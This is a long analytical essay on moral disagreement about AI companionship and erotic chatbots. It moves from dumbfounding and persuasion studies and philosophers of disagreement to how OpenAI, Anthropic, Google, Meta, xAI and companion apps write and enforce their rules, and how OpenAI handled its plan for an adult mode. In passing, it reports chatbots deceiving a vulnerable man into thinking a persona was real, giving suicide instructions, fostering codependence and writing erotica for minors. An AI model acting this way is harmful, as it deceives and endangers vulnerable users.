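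Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had not believed the story. They asked 24 undergraduates how believable it was that the episode would have no bad consequences, and the average answer was 20 out of 100. They then interviewed 28 others, of whom 21 disapproved. Nobody changed their mind after hearing the counterarguments, and 15 of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected bad consequences, and many explained that they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm could occur.

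In another study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove, because they believed the story was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, but four of them had still disapproved. After interviews about the inconsistency, only one remained dumbfounded, which the researchers reported as one in 53.

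That figure may understate how common dumbfounding is, because most of the 53 students had a reason and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. Comparing the two groups is more informative. Of the 14 students without a reason, four (29 percent) disapproved, compared with about 32 (82 percent) of the other 39. People's reasons and judgments clearly go together, but this doesn't establish which comes first. Someone may start to expect harm from an act because they already find it repugnant.

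In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that people who agree with a reason offered by a researcher may not have based their judgment on it. They counted people as having a reason only if they both endorsed it and gave it in their own words. In a second study, they also checked whether people applied the reason consistently elsewhere. By these standards, they did find dumbfounding. They also noted that the interviews that reduced Royzman's four cases to one had pressured students to seem consistent.

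This dispute is still open, but the interviews are a useful warning to anyone chairing a meeting about chatbot policy. A colleague who stops saying that erotic chat hurts people may still believe it, and may have stopped only because they think nobody wants to hear it again.

### Conversations that changed minds

*Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, describes a 2015 experiment with door-to-door canvassers in Miami. Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned 501 voters to a conversation of about ten minutes about transgender people or to one about recycling. In the conversation about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. These voters were more favourable to transgender people afterwards than those who talked about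 recycling, and the difference lasted at least three months.

Kalla and Broockman (2020) later tested which part of such conversations changes attitudes. In experiments on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorised immigrants, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters, attitudes shifted slightly, and the shift lasted at least four months.

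Nobody seems to have tried this with AI companionship, but it would not be hard. A canvasser could ask a sceptic about a time when he was lonely, or ask a companion user about a friend who withdrew from everyone else. If attitudes changed, that would not show which attitude was correct, because a moving story can either correct a prejudice or make an unusual case seem typical.

### Disagreeing about more than beliefs

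Some philosophers have argued that certain disputes would survive even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Charles Stevenson, in *Ethics and Language* (1944), distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people who want to eat together may agree about a restaurant's food and prices but still disagree in attitude, because one wants to go there and the other does not. Stevenson thought moral disputes were mainly of this kind, although disagreements about facts usually accompany them.

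In Stevenson's view, argument can resolve a moral dispute only as far as the conflicting attitudes depend on beliefs. If a father opposes AI romance because he expects it to make his son lonelier, evidence that it won't might change his attitude. If he simply finds it repellent, someone who disagrees can only try to change his feelings, for instance through vivid description. Stevenson allowed that almost any statement likely to alter an attitude could serve as a reason. Critics have objected that this blurs the difference between a good argument and an effective one. The objection matters here because a company with a large marketing budget can change many people's attitudes whether or not its arguments are good.

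W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) concerns words such as "art" and "democracy", whose proper use people dispute endlessly and sincerely. People use such a word to praise what it describes, they rank the parts of the concept differently, and how they apply it can change with circumstances. The rival sides also accept some common example as a model, and each side knows that others contest its use of the word.

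Friendship fits this description fairly well. Calling something a friendship normally means valuing it, and friendship includes affection, loyalty, shared history and concern for the other person. A chatbot with a good memory can offer patient attention every evening, but it doesn't need anything from its user. People who think friendship is mostly about being heard will therefore call the chatbot a friend more readily than people who think friendship is mostly about caring for someone else. Both groups can cite the same human friendships as their example. Neither a dictionary nor a definition in a developer's model specification could settle the disagreement.

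Gallie thought such arguments could still be useful, because rivals can force each other to improve their accounts. People who disagree about how to use a word can also agree on policy. For example, two people could disagree about whether a chatbot can be a friend but agree that it should not beg a user to stay.

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), Robert Fogelin claimed that argument works only when people share enough background beliefs and ways of settling questions. He called a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between those underlying commitments, and he thought the conditions for argument do not exist in such cases. A disagreement can be heated or stubborn without being deep. One of his examples was abortion, where the parties may agree on all the biology and still differ about what a person is.

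A Catholic who thinks sex belongs within marriage and a follower of Mill who thinks adults may do what harms nobody else probably have a deep disagreement in this sense, because neither accepts the other's test for a good objection. But few people hold only one principle. These two may both condemn lying, exploitation and cruelty, and could argue productively about whether a chatbot that claims to love its user is deceiving her. Fogelin's account applies best to particular points of dispute, and many of the disputes between companion users and their critics are ordinary disagreements about what the products do.

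### Why reasonable people still disagree

John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that disagreement would persist even among people free of ignorance, prejudice and self-interest. He listed six sources of such disagreement, which he called the burdens of judgment, and all six apply to disputes over companionship and erotica.

| Burden | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Evidence is complex and conflicting | One set of experiments found that talking to AI relieves loneliness, while a trial found that giving AI up does |
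| People who agree on what matters may weigh it differently | Two people may both care about comfort and dependence but rank them differently |
| Concepts are vague and have hard cases | People may disagree about whether a love scene that stops at the bedroom door is erotic content |
| People's whole experience of life shapes how they judge | A woman whose companion helped her through an illness and a counsellor who treats isolated clients have seen different things |
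| There are different kinds of moral consideration on both sides | Identity checks may protect children but cost adults privacy, and there is no common unit for comparing the two |
| No institution can make room for every value | A chatbot can't always stay in character and also regularly remind users that it is a machine |

Rawls's burdens of judgment do not cover disagreement that comes from bias or self-interest, so a company that favours erotic chat because it needs the revenue cannot appeal to them. He concluded that reasonable people should not use state power to impose a whole philosophy or religion on others who reasonably reject it, not that every view is equally good. Whether a private company has a similar duty is less clear. Many people would accept a small Christian firm making a chaste chatbot, but might object if the world's only three good models all followed that firm's rules.

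### What disagreement says about moral truth

Some philosophers think persistent disagreement is evidence that there is no moral truth to find. J. L. Mackie made this argument from relativity in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), noting that moral codes vary greatly between societies and periods. Scientists disagree too, but Mackie thought they did so because they drew uncertain conclusions from inadequate evidence. He argued that people's different ways of life better explain moral disagreement. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. By the same reasoning, people may come to approve of AI partners if enough of their friends have them.

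Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Mackie's argument against them is an inference to the best explanation, so they can reply by explaining moral disagreement in other ways. David Brink (1984) argued that many moral disputes depend on disagreements about non-moral facts, and that people could resolve many others by making their beliefs more coherent. Realists can also accept that a few questions have no single answer because the considerations are evenly balanced. David Enoch (2009) distinguished several arguments from disagreement and replied that realists can explain much moral disagreement, for instance by the way self-interest distorts people's judgment of what they owe to others. That explanation seems plausible for an industry selling companionship.

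The dispute over chatbots does not prove either side right. It involves large factual disagreements and obvious financial interests, as Brink and Enoch would expect. But Mackie could reply that Carol and Dennis would still disagree if both had perfect information and no money at stake, and it is hard to prove that making their views more coherent would bring them to agree.

Whether there is a truth about erotic chat also has limited practical importance for a developer. The company has no agreed way to find such a truth before deciding, and even if none exists, it can still criticise policies that rest on false beliefs or treat similar users differently without a reason.

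### When equally competent people dissent

A developer has to decide how confident to be in its views. Suppose its executives think erotic chat for adults is acceptable, then learn that people just as informed and careful, whom philosophers call epistemic peers, disagree.

David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally accurate in the past, but this time one calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. It would be odd for either to stay confident, because each knows that one of them has made a mistake and has no independent reason to think it was the other. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a similar position, known as the equal weight view. On a simple version of this view, an executive who is 80 percent confident in a launch and meets a peer who is 30 percent confident should end up at 55 percent. If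 the company required more than 70 percent confidence to launch, the disagreement alone would stop it.

Thomas Kelly (2005) replies that splitting the difference gives too little weight to the evidence itself. If two people have the same evidence and one of them has judged it correctly, her conclusion is better supported, and she doesn't have to abandon it merely because the other person made an error. In later work he accepted that a peer's opinion is also evidence, to be weighed with the rest. His position avoids the awkward result that two people who both reasoned badly could become reasonable just by averaging their conclusions. But it is hard to apply, because each side will believe that it judged the evidence correctly.

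The restaurant case is also unusually simple. Elga himself discusses two people who disagree about abortion and many related questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions, so neither regards the other as a peer, and the equal weight view does not require them to compromise. A liberal executive and a Catholic critic may be in this position, since they probably also disagree about contraception, pornography and marriage. Christensen would warn the executive against using the disputed views to dismiss the critic, because anyone could dismiss any opponent that way. But if she sets aside everything they disagree about, she may have too little left to judge his reliability.

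A company will find peers more easily on narrower questions. Engineers at Meta and OpenAI, for example, know roughly the same things about how often age checks fail, so if they disagree about the rate, both should become less sure. The number of people who share an opinion matters only if they formed it at least partly independently. Twenty executives who have read the same memo add little to what the first one said, and a thousand users repeating one popular post add little to the post.

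For values, the case for lowering confidence depends on whether moral realism is true. If Stevenson is right and two people mainly disagree in attitude, there may be no fact for either to have got wrong, though each could still have reason to compromise. If realists are right, moral confidence should be open to the same challenge as confidence in arithmetic. Even then, a less confident company has to choose a policy, and it can't determine from doubt alone whether permitting or refusing is the safer default.

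### Views that did change

Argument seems to have changed sexual morality at times. From 1868, English courts asked whether a publication tended to "deprave and corrupt" people open to such influences, and prosecutors could rely on isolated passages. Authors campaigned against this test, and the Obscene Publications Act 1959 required courts to consider a work as a whole and allowed a defence of literary merit. In 1960 a jury heard 35 defence witnesses and acquitted the publisher of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

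Attitudes to homosexuality changed even more. In Britain, the Wolfenden Committee recommended in 1957 that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should no longer be a crime. The judge Patrick Devlin argued that a society may use the law to protect its shared morality, and the philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered him with a modern version of Mill's principle. Parliament adopted the committee's recommendation for England and Wales in 1967. In the United States, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker showed in 1957 that experts could not tell gay men from straight men from their results on psychological tests. Her work, along with protests by gay activists, helped persuade the American Psychiatric Association to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973.

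According to Gallup, Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2023. The sociologist Dawn Baunach (2012) found that most of the change between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds rather than from older people dying. Argument was one cause, but many people also learned that a friend or relative was gay, and nobody can neatly separate the two effects.

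Not all sexual attitudes have become more permissive. In the General Social Survey, between about 70 and 80 percent of Americans have called extramarital sex always wrong in most years since the early 1970s. So a defender of erotic chatbots can't assume that today's critics will eventually seem as mistaken as past censors do. Opposition to homosexuality relied heavily on claims about illness and danger that turned out to be false, while the equivalent claims about companion chatbots are mostly untested.

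The British case also shows that people can settle a policy while still disagreeing about the morality behind it. In 1987, twenty years after Parliament changed the law, 64 percent of people told the British Social Attitudes survey that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. Many of them must have at least tolerated a law that allowed it.

### Too slow for a product launch

Parliament took ten years to act on the Wolfenden report, and the obscenity test of 1868 lasted more than ninety years. ChatGPT is less than four years old. A company that plans to release a romantic chatbot next spring cannot wait for the public to agree about it, even if people eventually would.

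Argument can still help in the months available, because a company needs to persuade far fewer people and can ask them narrower questions. Its staff might never agree on whether AI romance is good for people, but they could probably agree within a week that a companion should not make users feel guilty for leaving. Almost everyone already shares the values behind such a rule, so any remaining doubts are likely to be about facts, which people do change their minds about.

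Releasing the product may also change the attitudes people later use to judge it. If Mackie is right that people tend to approve of the way they already live, artificial partners would seem more acceptable once millions of people had them. A company could then cite public approval in 2035 as proof that it had been right in 2026. Finding out whether people had learned something or merely got used to the product would require asking what changed their minds, and whether they would accept the same reasons for a product they had never used.

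## How written company rules become the model's behaviour

A company that can't wait for agreement usually writes a rule and trains its model to follow it. Employees draft the rule, other models or contractors turn it into training examples, and operators add instructions of their own. The model then has to apply the result to requests nobody foresaw. OpenAI's rule against erotica is a good example because the company has published the text and described much of the process.

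### Who writes the rule

Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that staff from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other departments give input before a broad group approves the final version. Staff usually aim to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of current models. While developing its principles for users under 18, OpenAI also showed them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. Anthropic credits the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author of the constitution it published in January 2026, though several colleagues contributed.

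OpenAI's staff were pleasantly surprised by how often they could reach real consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely. But everyone involved had chosen to work for the same company, and one of the three goals at the top of the Spec is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". They could all agree to refuse erotica because it might harm the company, regardless of its effect on readers.

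### What the words leave open

In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to produce erotica except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". In the example under the rule, the story set on a train, the approved answer leaves out all explicit detail. Someone who read only the rule would probably expect ChatGPT to write a full love scene, since a short story is presumably artistic.

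People read OpenAI's policy on erotica in different ways. OpenAI had relaxed its wording in February 2025, describing the change as a move away from "AI paternalism", and Fortune (2025) reported that the new guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. On OpenAI's own forum, in a thread called *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No. Stop Sterilizing Art*, a user complained that ChatGPT claimed it would never allow explicit content again, and asked what OpenAI counted as erotica. The question was fair, but ChatGPT's prediction was worthless because a chatbot has no inside knowledge of its maker's plans.

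OpenAI's rules are looser for text that the user supplies. A novelist can paste in an explicit chapter and ask ChatGPT to translate it or correct the grammar, as long as the model adds nothing explicit. OpenAI reasons that a translation gives the user little harmful material they didn't already have. The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi, lists this as the only category where the February 2025 edition banned even transforming what the user supplies.

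In the same edition, OpenAI forbids relationships that undermine a user's human ties, a rule that is harder to apply. Whether a relationship does this depends on what happens over months between the user and people outside the conversation, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation. In practice the model can only avoid certain kinds of language, such as hints of an exclusive bond. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the rule in roughly those terms, as discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. Testers can check for this, but a companion that was always kind and never possessive might pass every check while its user gradually stopped seeing friends. In the British trial of warmer and colder models, moderate warmth produced the most attachment.

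### From text to training

A model doesn't need to look up the Spec before each reply, because training has already shaped how it responds. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described one such training method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), using policies that included one on erotic content. They gave a model a request and the relevant policy, and had it reason about how the policy applied before it answered. A second model with access to the policy scored the results, and the researchers kept the best. They then trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers with the policy text removed, so that it learned to recall the policy without being shown it. In a final stage, the scoring model rewarded new answers that fitted the policy.

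Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had introduced a related method. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Later, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principle, and those choices guide further training. Anthropic's current constitution is much longer and less like a list of principles, but the company still uses it to generate and rank training examples.

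With either method, models interpret the rule many thousands of times, and people check only some of the results. If the drafters never decided whether a romance novel is an "artistic context", the answer may depend on how the scoring model usually interprets that term.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a new edition, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that had only learned to avoid sexual words would correctly refuse to write explicit stories, but would also refuse a teenager's question about how conception works. The Spec anticipates this mistake by including a plain question about intercourse next to the train story and counting a refusal to answer it as a violation.

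Models can also be more permissive than their developers' rules allow. In April 2025 TechCrunch found that ChatGPT would write graphic erotica for accounts registered to minors. OpenAI's rules already forbade this, and the company blamed a bug.

### What operators and users can change

Until September 2025, the top two levels of authority in OpenAI's Spec had equal weight. That month OpenAI placed the "root" level above the "system" level, which contains the ban on erotica. OpenAI could therefore have lifted the ban for the adult mode it later shelved, but operators, the companies that build products on its models, still could not. Operators can always set stricter rules, such as forbidding kissing in a children's story app. OpenAI expects operators who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors.

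Anthropic's constitution lets operators give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping the person find other support in their life. Anthropic's usage policy, which also binds operators, forbids erotic chats and depictions of sex acts. An operator could therefore build a friendly companion on Claude but not an erotic one.

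Google's written rule is stricter than its technical controls. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024 version) bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification. But operators who use its Gemini models can loosen or switch off the filter for sexually explicit material, though not the protection against content that endangers children. A medical publisher needs that freedom because a filter can't easily distinguish a textbook from a sex scene. Since operators can change the filter, Google relies partly on their promise to obey the policy.

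Meta and xAI both develop and operate their own chatbots, so no separate developer limits what they put in the system prompt. Press reports from October 2026 quote the system prompt of Meta's Muse as calling adult sexual content "lawful expression and legitimate creative work". "Legitimate creative work" describes a novelist's use better than that of the fan Vanniall imitated, who wanted to practise approaching her. The instruction gives the model little reason to check the purpose of a sexual scene, because it treats all such scenes as legitimate writing.

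The instructions for Ani, an animated companion that xAI launched in Grok in July 2025, went much further. In a version that circulated online that month, xAI told the model to be a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. OpenAI rejects almost exactly that behaviour in its rule on human ties. A company can also change a system prompt quickly by editing a few lines, without retraining the model, so xAI could have made Ani less possessive in an afternoon.

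### The rules side by side

The table covers rules for adults and omits the settled prohibitions on content involving minors and on nonconsensual sexual images of real people. OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since October 2025, but its revision notes list no change to the rules for adults shown here. Nomi is a dedicated companion app.

| Company | Companionship | Erotic text | Erotic images | Who can change the default | Reason stated |
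|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed unless it undermines human relationships | No explicit detail outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts | Same rule as for text | Erotica: OpenAI only. Companionship limit: nobody within a conversation | Users' ties to other people; erotica only where appropriate to age |
| Anthropic | Support and personas allowed, with encouragement to find other support | Forbidden | Forbidden | Persona and tone: operators and users. Erotica: Anthropic only | Users' long-term wellbeing; none specific to erotica |
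| Google | No specific rule in its prohibited-use policy | Forbidden if made for sexual gratification | Same rule as for text | Google, with exceptions for education, art and science; operators control a filter | General prevention of harm |
| Meta (Muse) | Romantic and sexual roleplay for adults | Allowed | Suggestive images but no nudes in one performer's test | Meta; adults opt in by asking | "Lawful expression and legitimate creative work" |
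| xAI (Grok) | Offers romantic characters such as Ani | Allowed | Partly allowed for invented adults | xAI; users choose a character or mode | Users' freedom within the law |
| Nomi | The purpose of the app | No specific rule; the company may remove "objectionable" content | Same clause as for text | The company | Reluctance to "censor" its AI |

MIT Technology Review reported in February 2025 that a Nomi companion had given a user instructions for suicide. The company responded that it did not want to "censor" the bot's "language and thoughts". That reason defends the software's freedom, which protects nobody, even though it sounds like a defence of adult users' freedom.

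The last column has the least detail. OpenAI explains at length how it ranks instructions and why, but its Model Spec contains no argument that reading an explicit scene leaves an adult worse off. The three reasons for the original 2021 ban became public through a newspaper. Anthropic's usage policy lists the sexual content it forbids but doesn't explain why.

In its constitution, Anthropic gives Claude general guidance on contested questions. Claude should give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ, and should not volunteer its own opinion on hot-button issues. A user who asks Claude whether erotic chatbots are wrong should therefore hear the case on each side, even though Anthropic has already taken a side in its own policy. This isn't inconsistent, because Anthropic has to choose some policy. But if it thinks users deserve balanced arguments about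 other people's choices, it could also explain to them why it chose the policy it did.

### Testing whether the model complies

OpenAI published its first full test of how well its models follow the Spec in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses. OpenAI's own GPT-5 Thinking reads each reply along with the Spec and a note on what compliance means in that case. It scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

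GPT-4o complied with OpenAI's written rules 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. GPT-4o, the model whose users campaigned to keep it, was the least compliant of those tested. This doesn't mean that users loved it for breaking the rules, because OpenAI trained it before writing many of them, including the one on real-world ties, and the score covers everything from honesty to formatting.

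The highest-scoring model was also the grader and may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against human judgments of sample replies, which reduces this worry. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test does not weight clauses by importance or how often they matter in real use.

For companionship, the test is too small and its conversations are too short. It averages fewer than three conversations per clause, and a model that broke a rule one time in ten would still pass three separate tests of that rule 73 percent of the time. A few friendly messages also can't show what a model does after six months of nightly conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows longer. Companion users have some of the longest conversations, so a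 rule meant mainly for them may be least reliable in the long conversations where they need it.

Outsiders can also test the models themselves. Novelcrafter's *NSFW Model Testing Details* reports how several models handled requests for adult fiction in June 2026. Novelcrafter sells writing software and published only its own impressions, so this is weak evidence, but the results did not always match the developers' reputations. GPT-5.5 wrote most kinds of adult material freely and held back only on sex, as one would expect from the Spec. xAI is known as permissive, but its Grok 4.3 avoided the difficult topics by writing short summaries instead of scenes. A novelist choosing between the models would have learned more by trying them for an hour than by reading either company's rules.

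### Meta's unpublished standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It was more than 200 pages long and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

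The standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards noted that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but contractors who followed the document would still have marked such replies as acceptable.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, as Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* also reports. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Later that month, according to The Decoder (2025), another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and announced "interim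 changes" that stopped the chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers.

Almost nobody defends what Meta had permitted. The failure was that several departments approved it and no outsider could object. If Meta had published the standards, parents and reporters would have found the passage within days. Secrecy also made it hard to judge Meta's explanation that the examples contradicted its policies. Checking that explanation requires seeing the policy they contradicted, but Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document.

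The secrecy also hid choices about adults. Reuters found that the standards did not stop a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or suggesting a meeting. It reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties had been chatting with a flirtatious Meta persona, which assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and later died. Meta had privately decided the contested question of whether a chatbot may play a lover, along with whether it may insist to a confused man that it is a woman waiting in a flat, which few people would allow.

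Other developers keep some rules private too. OpenAI warns that the public Spec may not include every detail, and it keeps some detailed policies confidential because they contain dangerous information, such as exactly what a model must not reveal about weapons. That reason doesn't extend to erotica, because publishing precise rules about where a love scene has to stop wouldn't give anyone dangerous information.

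### What companion apps put in writing

Dedicated companion apps tend to publish contracts instead of model specifications. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic platforms chosen for their popularity. Three were Western (Grok's Ani, Nomi and Replika) and three were Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Two researchers coded every document independently, and the team settled unclear cases by discussion.

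They found that the companies treat intimate conversations much like any other data. All six may use what people tell their companions to train or improve their systems, and only three offer a way to refuse. Grok has a switch in its settings, Zhumengdao requires users to contact the company, and Maoxiang offers both. Replika claims a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to users' content, and Nomi's terms allow the company to use its own users' content in a sale of the business.

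Safeguards for minors differed more. The Chinese platforms check real names, and Maoxiang puts anyone it identifies as a minor into a restricted mode. Users with verified names cannot leave this mode until they turn 18. Replika and Nomi only state that their services are for adults and that they may delete underage accounts. Grok accepted users from age 13 and warned them that its output might include "sexual situations". Zhan and colleagues found a way to report problems but no technical restriction.

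Their strongest argument is that people accept the terms when they sign up, before they feel anything for the companion, and tend to reveal more as they become attached. Anyone who later regrets agreeing can usually stop only future use of their conversations, because a company can't easily remove a conversation from a model already trained on it.

Some of their conclusions are stronger than the documents support. They argue that the broad licences cancel out the option to refuse training, but a court might well hold a company to the more specific promise in its privacy policy. They acknowledge that ordinary assistants and smart-home devices have similar licences in their terms, but they did not compare those with the companion apps' licences. They studied only what companies wrote, so their analysis cannot show whether Nomi has ever passed a conversation to an investor.

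These contracts also do little to answer contested questions about companionship. A user can learn from the terms who owns her conversations and who bears the loss when the chatbot is wrong, but she would probably have to use the companion to find out whether it will plead with her to stay when she says goodnight.

### Rules that their authors can rewrite

OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, whose general principles need case law to settle hard cases. The comparison is useful, but no independent court interprets the Spec. OpenAI writes the rules, trains the model on them, grades the model's compliance and can amend the rules at any time. A user who thinks ChatGPT has misread the word "artistic" can complain on a forum but can't appeal to an independent body.

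She also had no say in choosing the people who drafted the rule. Readers don't choose a publisher's editors either, but few object, because there are thousands of publishers and a rejected author can try another. The objection to unelected rule-writers is therefore strongest against the few companies whose models many others build on. OpenAI has begun to gather public input on the Spec, though its own staff still approve the final text.

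Publishing the rules still gives outsiders some power. OpenAI argues that published rules help people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug, and the April 2025 episode with minors' accounts supports this. TechCrunch could compare what ChatGPT wrote with what OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI had to admit a fault. Critics of Muse's explicit chat can only ask Meta to justify its choice, because Meta's rules permit it.

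Written rules also let the public see when a company changes its policy, provided that the company keeps the old versions. OpenAI dates each revision and lists the main changes, so anyone can see that it added the limit on companionship in October 2025. Most of the companion platforms that Zhan and colleagues examined offered no earlier versions of their terms. xAI did keep an archive of Grok's terms, but those terms let it notify users of a change merely by updating the date at the top of the document. Users would have to check that date regularly to learn of a change.

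## How OpenAI decided about erotic chat in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive promised to relax the company's own rule against erotica for adult users. Five months later, the company shelved the plan. It has published very little about either decision, so most details come from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, and from internal documents that the Journal reviewed.

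### Before the announcement

OpenAI banned erotica in 2021, but from mid-2024 it said it was exploring how to allow it in "age-appropriate contexts". Also in 2024, a group of employees and executives suggested several pornography-related products, according to the Journal's report as republished by Hindustan Times. Colleagues replied that OpenAI was already struggling to make its main services safe, especially for users' mental health. OpenAI dropped the suggestions, which was easy to do because nobody outside the company was expecting the products.

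In August 2025, Altman still seemed to oppose erotic chat in ChatGPT. He told the video journalist Cleo Abram that some products, such as a "sex bot avatar", would quickly increase growth or revenue but conflict with OpenAI's long-term goals. He said he was proud of how little such products distracted the company, but added, "But sometimes we do get tempted", as quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

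### Altman's promise

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Hours later, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. He had not warned his staff, and the timing frustrated people inside the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Journal's report.

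Altman argued partly from a factual claim. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, but had since mitigated the serious problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". In *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, Landymore points out that in the same month OpenAI disclosed internal data suggesting that about half a million users a week showed signs of psychosis in their conversations. This doesn't refute Altman, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and may have become better at responding to people in crisis. But his argument did not address the risk that months of erotic chat could make healthy adults dependent on a chatbot, even one that handles crises well.

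The investor Mark Cuban replied the next day that parents would not trust the age checks and would push their children towards other chatbots. "Why take the risk?" he asked, according to Fortune (2025). He also said that nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be. Cuban had no access to OpenAI's data, but the commercial risk and the lack of evidence he raised later became part of the case for stopping.

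Altman answered that he had meant erotica as one example of greater freedom for adults, and that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films. This is a fair reply to people who want OpenAI to enforce their own view of sex on everyone, but nobody elected Altman to permit erotic chat either. In the American film industry, a ratings board rather than the studio decides which films get an R, so his comparison would also support having someone outside OpenAI check its decision.

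### The first delay

OpenAI did not release adult mode in December. On 11 December, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, told reporters that she expected it in the first quarter of 2026. Peters (2025), in *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*, reports that the company first wanted to improve its age prediction, which uses people's account activity to guess whether they are adults.

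This was the closest OpenAI came to publicly stating a condition for launch. The condition was sensible, because the system at one point mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults, according to the Journal's sources. But OpenAI does not appear to have said what error rate would be low enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met the condition.

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid explicit material and then had to train them to write some of it. When engineers used data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Next Web was relaying a Financial Times report that cited two unnamed people.

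OpenAI had seen a similar problem before ChatGPT existed. One of the Journal's sources recalled that an early interface for programmers turned innocent scenes between a father and daughter into incest an "uncomfortable amount of the time". The company's leaders therefore had reason to expect the problem when Altman promised a release within about two months.

A story about an illegal act, such as a crime novel, isn't necessarily illegal, although press reports describe these scenarios that way. The ban on sexual content involving minors was settled, but OpenAI still had to decide which other fictional acts to forbid. It also had to work out how to make a filter recognise them, and better engineering could help only with the filter.

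### The council objects

OpenAI had set up its council to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Like most advisory bodies, the council therefore could not delay a launch. The announcement also did not commit OpenAI to publishing the council's advice or explaining why it rejected any.

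The council had held its first session the week before Altman's post. OpenAI's description of it mentions discussions about what wellbeing is and how ChatGPT might help people in their lives, but does not mention erotica.

By January 2026 the council's members had expressed strong reservations about adult mode, and OpenAI had told them it was going ahead anyway. When they met company representatives that month, they were "unanimous—and furious", according to people familiar with the matter. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder says the council voted, but the Journal reports only unanimous objections, and a vote would not have bound OpenAI.

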